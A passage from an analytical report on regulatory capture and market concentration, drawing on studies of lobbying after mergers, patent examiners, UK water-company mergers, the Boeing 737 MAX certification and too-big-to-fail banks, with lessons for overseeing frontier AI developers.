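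A frontier developer hardly needs to donate to get a meeting, because officials want to hear from the few companies that build the most capable models. The result may matter more for groups of parents or researchers who want stricter rules. If they have given nothing, they are in the position of the ordinary constituents and will mostly meet junior staff. But a meeting is not evidence of capture, and Kalla and Broockman did not measure whether anyone changed a vote or a rule afterwards.

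### Whether mergers increase lobbying

If Olson was right that firms leave the cost of lobbying to one another, a merger should increase spending on lobbying. In an industry of four equal developers, each ignores the three quarters of the gain from lobbying that goes to its rivals. If two of them merged, the new company would ignore only half, and should spend more than the two did combined. But a merger could also reduce spending, since the new company doesn't need two teams in Washington.

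Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, studied American data on mergers, lobbying and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017. They used a panel event study to compare changes in spending around mergers with spending where no merger took place at that time. They also used a differential exposure design, which compares groups that mergers affected to different degrees. With both methods, they found large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers. Companies also became more likely to set up their first in-house lobbying team or their first political action committee, the legal vehicle for corporate campaign money. The evidence on the amount of campaign contributions was weaker.

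Trade associations also lobbied more. This helps rule out the explanation that the increase only reflects two companies' budgets being added together, since that would not raise what their association spends. In an earlier version of the study, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2021) explained the results much as Olson would have, saying that the merger solved part of the coordination problem.

This is the most direct evidence that concentration increases attempts at influence, but it has two weaknesses. First, companies choose when to merge, and the same event, such as the prospect of new regulation, could lead a company both to buy a rival and to hire lobbyists. Lobbying for approval of the merger itself is a less convincing explanation, because that spending should stop once the deal is done. Second, Cowgill and colleagues measured lobbying effort but did not test whether it got merged companies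 better rules.

A merger also changes both the size of the company and the number of its rivals. In AI, these have sometimes changed separately. When xAI became part of SpaceX, it gained a much larger parent, but the number of frontier developers stayed the same. If developers failed in a bust and the survivors bought what was left, as Wheeler fears, both would change, and the findings would apply more closely. Even then, most of the American industries in the data started with many more than four leading firms. A merger may increase lobbying less when the developers already gain enough to lobby alone.

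### Leniency toward future employers

Some officials may favor a company because they hope to work there. Patents are a good place to look for this because each decision is recorded with the examiner's name. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office to the examiners' later careers. The data cover more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications, according to the law firm Boult, and around 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms that handle patents. The "industry" in this study is therefore the lawyers who file applications, rather than the inventors they represent.

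Patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also struck out fewer of those firms' claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent covers. The difference averaged 1.42 claims, Tabakovic and Wollmann report in an appendix.

Several findings suggest that examiners were lenient in order to please possible future employers. If good law firms were simply filing strong applications and recruiting good examiners, the patents in question should have been better. Instead they were broader but of lower quality, judged by how often later patents cited them. Examiners were also lenient toward firms that never hired them but plausibly might have, which Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017), in *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, inferred from the firms' locations. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions, a pattern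 that friendship between an examiner and one firm would not produce.

Because there are only a few frontier developers, an official who specializes in AI safety probably has to judge every company that might later offer them a well-paid job. Leniency toward possible employers could then extend to the whole industry. It would probably be greatest during a hiring boom, which is also when governments find it hardest to keep technical staff. However, each examiner in the data made about a hundred decisions, most of which attracted little attention. A decision about a frontier model is likely to involve many officials and much press coverage, so one official has less room to favor a company unnoticed.

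Evidence from other agencies is mixed. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) compares earlier research and concludes that the revolving door's effect varies by agency. For division heads at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, the concern is cultural capture, in which regulators adopt the industry's outlook through shared background or contact. That could happen even if no regulator hoped for an industry job, so a ban on taking one would not prevent it.

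### What a regulator loses when two companies merge

Britain's water industry offers evidence on how mergers affect the information available to a regulator. Each water company in England and Wales is a monopoly in its own area, which is the situation for which Shleifer designed yardstick comparison. The regulator, Ofwat, compares the companies to set their prices and service targets. Mergers between all but the smallest companies therefore face a special test, in which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must assess whether the merger would harm, or in legal terms "prejudice", Ofwat's ability to make these comparisons.

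Ordinary merger review tests for harm to competition, and a merger can pass that test while still making it harder for a regulator to compare firms. In November 2021, the CMA cleared the utility company Pennon's purchase of Bristol Water on competition grounds. In a separate decision, *Completed acquisition by Pennon Group plc of Bristol Water Holdings UK Limited* (2022), it found that the same purchase could prejudice Ofwat's comparisons between water companies.

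An earlier Pennon purchase shows how officials put a value on a lost comparison. Pennon already owned South West Water when it bought Bournemouth Water in April 2015, which reduced the number of companies from 18 to 17. Bournemouth ranked first for efficiency in supplying water and South West second. Ofwat sets a benchmark near the top of this ranking and makes weaker companies catch up with it, so losing a leader could make the target easier for everyone. The CMA's *Pennon Group and Bournemouth Water* (2015) estimated the effect on each use that Ofwat makes of comparisons:

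| Use of comparisons | Estimated effect of the merger |
|---|---|
| Precision of cost estimates | About 4% worse, equal to £6.3 million a year of extra uncertainty across the industry |
| Efficiency benchmark | A loss to customers of about £9 million over 25 years by one method, none by another |
| Prices for billing and customer service | A slightly stricter benchmark, which helps customers |
| Targets for supply interruptions and for complaints about water quality | A possible loss of £15 million to £23 million over five years |
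| Penalties for poor customer service | About £2.8 million lower over eight years |
| Spreading good practice | No adverse effect |

The CMA calculated that having one company fewer would widen Ofwat's margin of error from 4.90% to 5.08% of estimated costs, an increase of about £350,000 a year for the average company. For comparison, the industry earned about £5.2 billion a year from this part of its business. The CMA warned against reading the increase as a loss to customers, since the errors could make prices too low as well as too high.

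The CMA concluded that these effects, even combined, were too small to count as prejudice. Ofwat agreed that they were relatively small but thought they were significant enough to qualify. Ofwat did not oppose the merger but mainly wanted conditions attached, which the CMA can consider only if it finds prejudice.

The estimates depended heavily on assumptions. Before its formal submission, Pennon estimated that losing Bournemouth from Ofwat's cost models would cause about £35 million of harm over 30 years. In the submission, it instead estimated a benefit of between £1 million and £46 million, a change that surprised Ofwat.

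A later case shows how a merger can appear to improve a regulator's information. In 2024, Pennon bought SES Water, an inefficient company south of London, and Pennon's consultants calculated that the merger would make the benchmark stricter in most scenarios. Ofwat traced this to the formula used to calculate the benchmark. The consultants had set it at the upper quartile, the point that separates the most efficient quarter of companies from the rest. That point is the fifth most efficient company when there are 17, but falls between the fourth and fifth when there are 16, so the benchmark becomes stricter even though no company has become more efficient.

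Removing an unusual company can also make the remaining data look tidier. The CMA's *Completed Acquisition by Pennon Group Plc of Sumisho Osaka Gas Water UK* (2024), its decision on the SES purchase, points out that a large gap between two similar companies may be what a regulator needs to see. If a careless AI developer merged with a careful one, their average might look unremarkable, and the regulator would lose its clearest evidence that better practice was possible.

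The CMA found a realistic prospect of prejudice in the SES case, although Pennon had conceded the point to speed up the process. It also noted that each further merger is likely to do more harm because fewer companies remain. As a rough illustration, if a regulator judges firms against a plain average, going from 18 firms to 17 raises the standard error of that average by about 3%, and going from four to three raises it by about 15%. In the Bristol case, Pennon argued that Ofwat could regulate well with far fewer companies, but the CMA did not find this credible unless Ofwat substantially rethought its methods.

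Morningstar's *UK CMA may clear Pennon acquisition of Sutton & East Surrey* describes Pennon's offer to keep reporting SES Water's results separately from the rest of the group. Separate figures are useful in the water industry because much of a company's performance depends on local pipes and managers. They would be less useful if two AI developers merged, because the two would soon share researchers, training methods and probably flaws. Before an AI regulator could compare developers, they would also need to report incidents and test results under common definitions, as water companies already do for leaks and interruptions.

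### The limit these studies share

Each of these studies isolates one channel, and none varies the number of firms in an industry whose product could cause a catastrophe. The merger study comes closest to varying the number of firms, but it measures lobbying, not safety. The water cases estimate what would happen with one fewer company, and the worst outcome they consider is higher bills and poorer service.

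The best of these studies dealt with harm that could be measured directly. Duflo and colleagues could send someone back to a chimney within days to check whether an auditor had lied. But a regulator that overlooks a catastrophic flaw in an AI model might see no sign of the mistake for years, and a long run without accidents would look the same under good oversight and bad. For rare disasters, the best available evidence is usually a detailed investigation afterward. Such an investigation can follow several channels at once, but it can't show what would have happened if the industry had had more firms.

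## What the investigations of Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration found

Crashes of two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing is the only American company that builds large passenger jets. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every design, had let Boeing employees do most of the approving. The investigations that followed show in unusual detail what a regulator can miss when it delegates much of its work to the dominant company it regulates.

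Much of the detail comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Staff of the Democratic majority wrote it after an 18-month investigation in which they gathered about 600,000 pages of records. The FAA was then part of a Republican administration, although it had done most of the certification work under a Democratic president. The staff's judgments, including their use of the phrase "regulatory capture", deserve more caution than the emails and dates they published.

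### How a manufacturer approves its own designs

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years. Under the older system, it appointed individual engineers, each with a contact at the agency. A rule adopted in 2005 created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) program, which authorizes a whole company instead. The company chooses and manages the employees who act for the FAA. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees.

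Certifying a new design takes four steps:

1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on a plan that divides the project into separate tasks.
2. The FAA decides which tasks to keep. Under the program, it should delegate designs that are low-risk or well understood and keep those that are new or critical to safety.
3. The manufacturer's engineers show that each part of the design meets the rules. If the FAA has delegated the task, an authorized representative decides on its behalf whether the design complies.
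4. The FAA reviews the representatives' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues a type certificate for the design.

The division of tasks between the FAA and a manufacturer can change during certification. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, or about a third, according to a government audit that the House committee cites. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. Such a high share may not have been unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

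Which tasks the FAA delegated matters more than how many. A panel of American and foreign regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that the agency at first kept responsibility for safety documents on MCAS, the software involved in both crashes, but later delegated it. The panel also noted that the FAA let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans from the start. This did not appear to be common practice at other companies, though the panel had not examined them all.

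Authorized representatives depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion, as an AI company's in-house safety testers do. The 2005 rule also put Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions the engineers had to answer. This saved the agency time but left worried representatives with no easy way to reach it.

### How MCAS got through

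In 2011 Boeing faced a new fuel-efficient competitor, the Airbus A320neo, and decided to put larger engines on the 737 instead of designing a new plane. The 737 sits low to the ground, so engineers mounted the engines farther forward and higher up. This tended to make the nose rise further when the plane was already climbing steeply. Boeing added MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

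MCAS relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The sensor gave false readings on both accident flights. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, until the pilots could not recover.

The House committee's records show how often people at Boeing came close to the problem, and how little of this reached the FAA:

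| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | In a simulator, a test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, although federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds |
| June 2013 | Employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an older system, because a "new function" might require more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed | No sign that the representative passed this on |
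| December 2015 | A representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could make MCAS misbehave | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS that could act at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual | FAA test pilots knew about the redesign, but the office that approved the removal did not |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing found no real violation of a requirement and made small adjustments | Nothing |

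Boeing disputes part of this account. Its lawyer told the committee that the 2013 meeting had ended with a decision to keep using the name MCAS. The committee's staff replied that, according to the meeting record, the decision applied only inside the company. The staff also acknowledged that they could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two events of March 2016.

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who reported false readings, Boeing's representatives in most of these cases asked good questions or had the right information, but no rule required them to tell the FAA. A duty to report unresolved safety concerns might have helped, especially if representatives could take them directly to the agency, whereas a ban on false reports would have made little difference.

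The FAA also failed to share information internally. Its test pilots had flown with the new version of MCAS but didn't tell the office that oversees Boeing, which learned of the redesign only after the first crash. No single official was responsible for following the whole project.

### Managers who overruled their engineers

Boeing surveyed its representatives in November 2016, while they were working on the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% had perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the House committee. Two former leaders of the MAX program told the committee's staff that they knew about the survey but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

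FAA employees had similar complaints about their own managers. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure, for example from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Across the whole safety organization, 43% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. But only a quarter of the organization's 7,147 employees replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply. If none of the others shared the concern about delegation, the true figure would be 11%. Still, 71% of respondents said that their immediate manager supported safety.

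Two disputes provide stronger evidence, because they show what managers did when Boeing and their own engineers disagreed.

One dispute concerned the cables that control the MAX's rudder. In 1989 an engine on a DC-10 broke apart and cut the plane's hydraulic lines, and 112 people died in the crash landing. Federal rules therefore require designers to limit the damage that engine fragments can do. FAA managers proposed to accept the MAX's rudder cables without a design change, but at least six specialists refused to agree. In January 2017 an internal expert panel found that the proposal fell short of the minimum level of safety, and a review board supported the panel. Altogether, at least 18 FAA officials, including four managers, recommended against accepting the design, but the responsible manager closed the matter in Boeing's favor.

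The other dispute concerned the copper foil in the 787's wings, which spreads the current from a lightning strike and so helps keep the fuel from igniting. Boeing decided in late 2018 that the foil was unnecessary and built about 40 sets of wings without it before getting approval. On February 22, 2019, the FAA office that oversees Boeing rejected the change. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

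An FAA official told the committee's staff that Boeing had built the wings before getting approval so that a refusal would cost the company millions of dollars. The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, replied that manufacturers may build whatever they like at their own risk, as long as they don't deliver it without approval. Boeing delivered none of these planes before the FAA approved the change.

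Managers can have good reasons to overrule specialists, and neither decision caused either MAX crash. But an earlier case shows that ignoring specialists can be dangerous. According to a former FAA engineer, a colleague proposed enclosing the 787's lithium batteries in a steel box, but managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who did not require one. After batteries on two planes overheated in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and made Boeing install such a box.

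### A settlement too small to deter

By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, mostly over its failure to fix known problems or prevent them from recurring. It settled all of them for $12 million, plus up to $24 million more if Boeing broke its promises. The House committee points out that Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. The initial payment was 0.015% of that.

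The settlement looks especially small next to gross profit, which is calculated before subtracting costs such as research. It is more useful to compare the settlement with what Boeing could gain by avoiding regulatory demands. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training, and Southwest's first order was for 150 planes. The discount on that order alone could have cost Boeing more than 12 times the settlement.

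The FAA was also penalizing companies less often. In 2015 it adopted a policy of resolving more violations through counseling and training. A congressional audit found that enforcement actions by the FAA's aircraft certification office fell 90% between 2012 and 2019, and that the agency had not evaluated whether the new approach improved safety. Fewer penalties don't necessarily mean weaker oversight, since a company may disclose more when it doesn't expect a fine. But when the FAA opened a case in November 2018 about undue pressure on Boeing's representatives, Boeing asked for three extensions before sending a response that the agency rejected.

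### The case for delegation

Five aviation experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary reviewed the same process and reached a much more favorable conclusion. In the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), they found the FAA's certification system effective and warned that dismantling delegation could undermine safety. In their view, delegation lets the agency use its limited staff where they do the most good.

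The Special Committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the required process in certifying the MAX. It found that the FAA had initially delegated 35 of the 93 certification plans. The agency had kept approval of the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating it, and both Boeing and FAA pilots had tested MCAS in flight. Inspectors had assumed that an MCAS malfunction would look like a familiar stabilizer fault that pilots already trained for.

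These points weaken the claim that the FAA left the review of MCAS entirely to Boeing. But the FAA office responsible for Boeing did not know about the 2016 redesign, so much of its earlier review concerned a weaker version of the system. The Special Committee also describes its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory". It relied on discussions with the FAA, Boeing and others in the industry, and did not investigate the crashes or evaluate the software.

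The committee's safety statistics have a similar limit. The committee credits improvements in technology, training, procedures and oversight with reducing the air carrier fatality rate from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. With about a billion passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 implies only about six deaths, so it leaves out the 346 people who died on foreign airlines in the two MAX crashes, both of which happened in fiscal 2019. The rate is a good measure of how safe it was to fly with an American carrier, but not of how safe American-designed aircraft were.

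In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but found that weaknesses in it had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of the software until after the first crash, and the ODA structure did not ensure that Boeing's representatives were independent enough.

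The three reviews disagree less about the facts than about what following the process shows. The Special Committee counts the FAA's adherence to the process in its favor. The House staff treat two crashes of a plane model that complied with the rules as proof that the rules were inadequate. The House staff's reading is more convincing for MCAS, because the people who knew most about its risks could follow the process without telling the FAA about them.

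### Capture, staffing, Congress or the lack of a rival

The lightning decision comes closest to capture. Boeing appealed, FAA managers overruled their experts within days, and one agency employee objected in writing that delivery schedules were influencing safety decisions. The rudder decision looks similar, although the published record contains less about why the manager sided with Boeing. MCAS is a poor example of capture. Most of the FAA officials who might have objected never learned what the software could do, so an honest and impartial regulator could have made the same mistake.

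That ignorance was partly due to thin staffing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had 45 employees overseeing Boeing's 1,500 representatives, or one for every 33. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, six of them senior, and the FAA had two technical staff on each Boeing program. A 2015 audit had already found that the FAA had no reliable way to determine how many staff it needed, and that its inspections often found paperwork errors instead of serious hazards.

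More staff would probably have helped, but understaffing doesn't fully explain the FAA's failures. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said that its certification took 200,000 hours and was the most extensive in the company's history, yet the FAA still missed the danger from the batteries. Extra engineers also can't help if their managers overrule them.

Congress had encouraged delegation for years. In 2012 it ordered the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The agency set up a committee led by Bahrami and a Boeing employee who worked on the ODA program, then used the committee's recommendations to expand delegation. Bahrami later worked for the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that includes Boeing, before returning to the FAA in 2017. A law signed in October 2018, weeks before the first crash, set full use of delegation as one of the agency's goals.

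Boeing may still have influenced its regulator, because a company can also shape the instructions that Congress gives an agency. The changes may have been reasonable when officials adopted them, since other manufacturers also wanted faster approvals and American air travel was getting safer. The strongest warning came from the FAA's unions, which wrote in February 2017 that it contradicted human nature to assume that a company with a large financial incentive would always judge its own compliance correctly.

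Boeing's position as the only American maker of large jets is the hardest explanation to test. The FAA had a special office for Boeing and no similar domestic company to compare it with. But Boeing faced strong competition from Airbus for airline orders, which made it rush the MAX. Another American manufacturer might have given the FAA a better basis for comparison, but it might also have increased the commercial pressure.

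If smaller companies in the same program faced stricter oversight for similar work, Boeing's size or importance would be a more likely cause. The House staff investigated only Boeing's ODA program, so their findings don't allow this comparison. The panel's remark about certification plans is a hint that Boeing received unusual freedom, but the comparison is incomplete and can't show whether the reason was Boeing's size, its experience or the complexity of its planes.

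Boeing was not too big to regulate in the strict sense. The FAA grounded the 787 for more than three months in 2013, and the MAX was still grounded when the House committee reported, 18 months after the second crash. However, the FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and Canada had. Officials imposed very costly measures once the danger was public, but they were more accommodating earlier, when they had to choose between delaying a delivery and accepting a risk that might never materialize.

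The evidence suggests that withheld information and poor communication mattered most for MCAS, and that the FAA's small staff made both problems harder to overcome. Industry influence better explains the rudder and lightning decisions, and it probably also contributed to the rules that gave Boeing so much authority.

### How Europe oversees Airbus

Like the United States, Europe has a single maker of large jets, Airbus, and its regulator relies heavily on that company's employees. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves Airbus as a design organization. Airbus engineers show that a design meets the rules, other Airbus engineers check their work, and EASA decides which parts to examine itself, depending on their novelty and risk.

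The main difference is that in Europe the checkers act for Airbus, which is responsible for their findings, while Boeing's checkers act for the FAA even though they work for Boeing. The European arrangement makes it clearer that a company is vouching for itself, so officials may be less likely to mistake its findings for the government's. But the European checkers are just as dependent on their employer.

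Europe's system has not prevented every similar flaw. In 2008 an Airbus A330 operated by Qantas suddenly pitched down twice after its computers misread faulty data about the angle of attack, injuring more than 100 people. European authorities had approved that design before EASA existed. EASA accepted the MAX in 2017, relying largely on the FAA's work, and also missed the problem with MCAS.

After the second MAX crash, however, EASA suspended flights a day before the FAA. It had less reason to worry about the effect on Boeing, and it later did its own review of the redesigned plane. A foreign regulator can therefore provide a check that a dominant company's home regulator can't, as long as it doesn't rely on the home regulator's work. There are only two manufacturers and very few comparable accidents, so comparing Boeing with Airbus can't show which system is safer.

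### Reforms and the return of Boeing's authority

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA a say in who becomes a representative. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical system. These changes directly address the failures behind MCAS.

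Congress was less firm about another part of the law. The 737 is the only Boeing airliner without a modern system that ranks warnings for the crew, because the FAA had accepted that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and expensive. The 2020 law required such a system on any plane approved after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were going to miss that deadline, and Boeing suggested it might cancel one of them. Congress exempted both in return for other safety improvements. Boeing's importance may have given it influence that a smaller company would have lacked, though keeping the same cockpit in all versions of the MAX also had some safety benefits.

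The next serious accident was caused by a manufacturing error, not a flaw in the approved design. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening flew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts after removing the panel for a repair.

Design approval and the final check of each aircraft catch different kinds of fault:

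| | Design approval | Final check of each aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Type certificate | Airworthiness certificate |
| Purpose | To establish that the design meets safety rules | To establish that the finished plane matches the design and is safe to fly |
| Example of a failure | MCAS could act on one faulty sensor | The door panel had no bolts |
| Who did the work | The FAA and, increasingly, Boeing's representatives | The FAA for the MAX from 2019 and the 787 from 2022; shared with Boeing from September 2025; Boeing again from July 2026 |

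A perfect final inspection would have passed every MAX with the faulty version of MCAS, since that was the approved design. A final inspection might have caught the fault in the door panel, but the FAA had taken over airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and had itself approved that plane for delivery. Ending delegation to Boeing at this last step did not help because the cabin wall already covered the place where the bolts were missing.

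After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 planes a month. This was a narrower and more credible penalty than grounding the fleet, because airlines could keep flying their planes while Boeing lost revenue until it improved. The FAA could also relax the limit gradually as Boeing's performance improved.

In February 2024 an expert panel required by the 2020 law made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. The FAA accepted them all, according to its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). The panel found that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against representatives, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoffs. In October 2024 government auditors concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective.

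From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and the 787. The FAA found that the two were reaching similar results, and in July 2026 it let Boeing resume issuing all of the certificates (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). By then the FAA had raised the production limit to 47 a month. It said government inspectors would stay in the factories and could now spend more time looking for defects earlier in production.

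That is a sensible use of inspectors, given where the door panel went wrong. The trial is moderately good evidence that Boeing's final checks had improved, because the FAA could compare them with its own. But Boeing knew about the comparison and knew that its authority depended on the result. Unannounced second inspections of the same planes, like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, would have been more convincing. They would still be worthwhile now, since *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) describes Boeing as increasing production.

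Little can be inferred about design approval from the July 2026 decision, because workers can become better at building a plane to specification without becoming more willing to report a flaw in the specification. The OIG still lists two of its 14 recommendations from 2021 as open, and both concern design. One is to update the rule for adding new technology to existing models, and the other is to clarify the role of the FAA group that reviews pilot training.

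### What one failure can prove

The MAX is a single case, but it is well documented, and it shows that a company's representatives can recognize a danger, follow the rules and still leave the regulator uninformed. It also shows that a special office for one company may not understand that company's most important product. Anyone who argues that delegation is safe because representatives have a duty to the government has to explain both facts.

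The House investigation of the MAX can't show how often delegation fails. To measure that, investigators would need to know how many flaws representatives missed across all the designs they approved, and how many flaws FAA engineers missed in similar work. The House staff studied the MAX because it had crashed. The records of planes that never had an accident might contain similar emails about schedule pressure and dismissed concerns.

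If manufacturers do 94% of certification activities, about 94% of mistakes would occur in delegated work even if company employees and government engineers were equally careful. Finding that Boeing's representatives had handled a faulty system is therefore weak evidence that delegation caused the fault. The evidence that they knew about specific dangers and did not report them is much stronger, because a different arrangement could have changed the outcome at that step.

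An agency could estimate the rate by choosing delegated approvals at random, including those of planes with spotless records, and having independent engineers repeat them. It could do the same for approvals by its own staff. This would be expensive, and both the original reviewers and the independent engineers might still miss rare combinations of faults, but the agency could evaluate delegation without waiting for an accident.

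## What data on the largest banks show about size, supervision and punishment

Banking allows comparisons that the Boeing investigators could not make, because the United States has thousands of banks of every size, examiners rate each of them regularly, and every day investors price the risk that a large one will fail. The largest banks get closer supervision than similar banks elsewhere, but they also borrow more cheaply, and prosecutors have sometimes held back from charging them.

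### How an expected rescue becomes a subsidy

Investors often believe that a government would rescue a very large bank, even though no law promises it. Economists call this belief an implicit guarantee. Lenders charge the bank less interest because they expect the government to repay them if it fails.

Suppose a bank has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, and its lenders would then lose 40% of their money. They need about 0.4 percentage points of extra interest to cover the expected loss. If they think the government would repay them in three failures out of four, 0.1 points is enough. The bank's saving is:

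s = p × ℓ × b

Here p is the chance of failure, ℓ is the share of their money that lenders would lose, and b is the chance of a rescue. In the example, s is 0.3 percentage points, which is worth $3 billion a year on $1 trillion of debt, even if the government never pays anything.

The guarantee also makes lenders less responsive to risk. If the bank took risks that doubled its chance of failing, lenders without a guarantee would charge another 0.4 points, or $4 billion a year. With the guarantee, they would charge only another 0.1 points, or $1 billion. This creates moral hazard, because the bank keeps the profits from the added risk but pays only a quarter of the extra interest it would owe without the guarantee.

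An advantage of 0.3 points is within the range of published estimates. The International Monetary Fund put it at 0.15 points or more in the United States and as much as 0.6 to 0.9 in the euro area, according to Global Risk Insights' *“Too Big to Fail” banks enjoy lower funding costs despite stronger regulations*. But nobody can observe the guarantee itself, and large banks may also borrow cheaply because they are diversified or because investors can easily resell their bonds.

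The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) compared market prices in several ways to isolate the guarantee. One method uses credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against a borrower's default. If a rescue would save lenders but not shareholders, the bank's share price reflects only the risk of trouble, while the swap price reflects both that risk and the chance of a rescue. The gap between the actual swap price and the one implied by the share price is then an estimate of the guarantee.

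| What researchers compare | What the FSB found about the largest banks' advantage |
|---|---|
| Interest on bonds from large banks and other banks | Lower than before the crisis for Canada's global banks, absent throughout in the EU as a whole, and present in Germany with no clear decline |
| Swap prices of large banks and other banks | Much lower in 2012–2019 than in 2009–2011 |
| Actual swap prices and those implied by share prices | Much lower since 2012, but still above the level before the crisis |
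| Returns on shares in large banks and other banks | Lower since the reforms, but about the same as before the crisis |

### Whether the reforms after 2008 removed the subsidy

After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed to make large banks safer and easier to close. Banks had to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before lenders lose anything. The largest also had to issue debt that authorities can cancel or turn into shares when a bank fails, which is called a bail-in. Countries gave their authorities powers to restructure or close a bank outside ordinary bankruptcy, a process regulators call resolution.

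The FSB concluded that these reforms had reduced moral hazard and brought net benefits to society. It also found that the largest banks' funding advantage had fallen from its peak but was still at least as high as before the crisis. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), a Liberty Street Economics post by the New York Fed economist who produced the estimates from share returns, reports that the largest banks' cost of equity was 1.57 percentage points lower than that of other large banks before the crisis, 2.37 points lower between the crisis and the reforms, and 1.37 points lower afterwards. These figures measure the return shareholders require, so multiplying them by a bank's debt would greatly exaggerate the subsidy.

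Neither comparison over time isolates the effect of the reforms. The advantage can shrink because lenders expect fewer rescues or because banks are less likely to need one, and more capital alone would have made banks less likely to fail. The FSB also acknowledges that the period before the crisis is a poor benchmark, because investors then underestimated the risks. If they now see more risk but the advantage is the same size, they may be less confident of a rescue than they were in 2006.

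Differences between countries are more informative. The advantage tended to be lower in countries that had carried out more of the resolution reforms. Investors also demanded more interest on debt that authorities could use in a bail-in, especially from riskier banks, which suggests they were not sure of a rescue. But the advantage tended to be larger where the banking sector was large relative to the economy and where the government had little debt. Investors apparently considered both whether a government would need to rescue its banks and whether it could afford to.

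The economist Martin Hellwig was less optimistic. In *Twelve Years after the Financial Crisis* (Hellwig, 2021), a response to the FSB's consultation draft, he described the financial system as "safer, but not safe". He objected that the FSB treated capital mainly as protection against bankruptcy and a check on risk-taking, when it also determines how a surviving bank reacts to losses. If a bank's capital equals 2% of its assets, a loss of 1% of assets wipes out half its capital, and unless it raises more, it must sell or run down about half its assets to restore the ratio. A bank that started with 20% would have to shrink by only about 5%. Many banks shrinking at once can cause a recession even if none fails.

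Hellwig's main objection was that authorities would not dare to use resolution on a very large bank. He gave several reasons:

- A bank in resolution needs money to keep operating. Deutsche Bank or BNP Paribas might need more than €1 trillion, and Europe had no fund anywhere near that size.
- Authorities must decide over a weekend how much each creditor loses, but valuing a bank takes much longer. When Banco Popular failed in Spain in 2017, its auditors had two weeks and produced only a provisional valuation.
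- A bank with essential operations in several countries needs a single authority in charge, and other governments may not trust that authority to keep their own services running.
- Voters often sympathize with the creditors. Bail-ins caused outrage in Italy, and Slovenian prosecutors opened criminal investigations of the officials responsible for one.

The FSB said less about politics, though it conceded that it could not rule out future political intervention. Both assessments relied on indirect evidence because none of the largest banks had failed since the reforms.

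### Credit Suisse as the test

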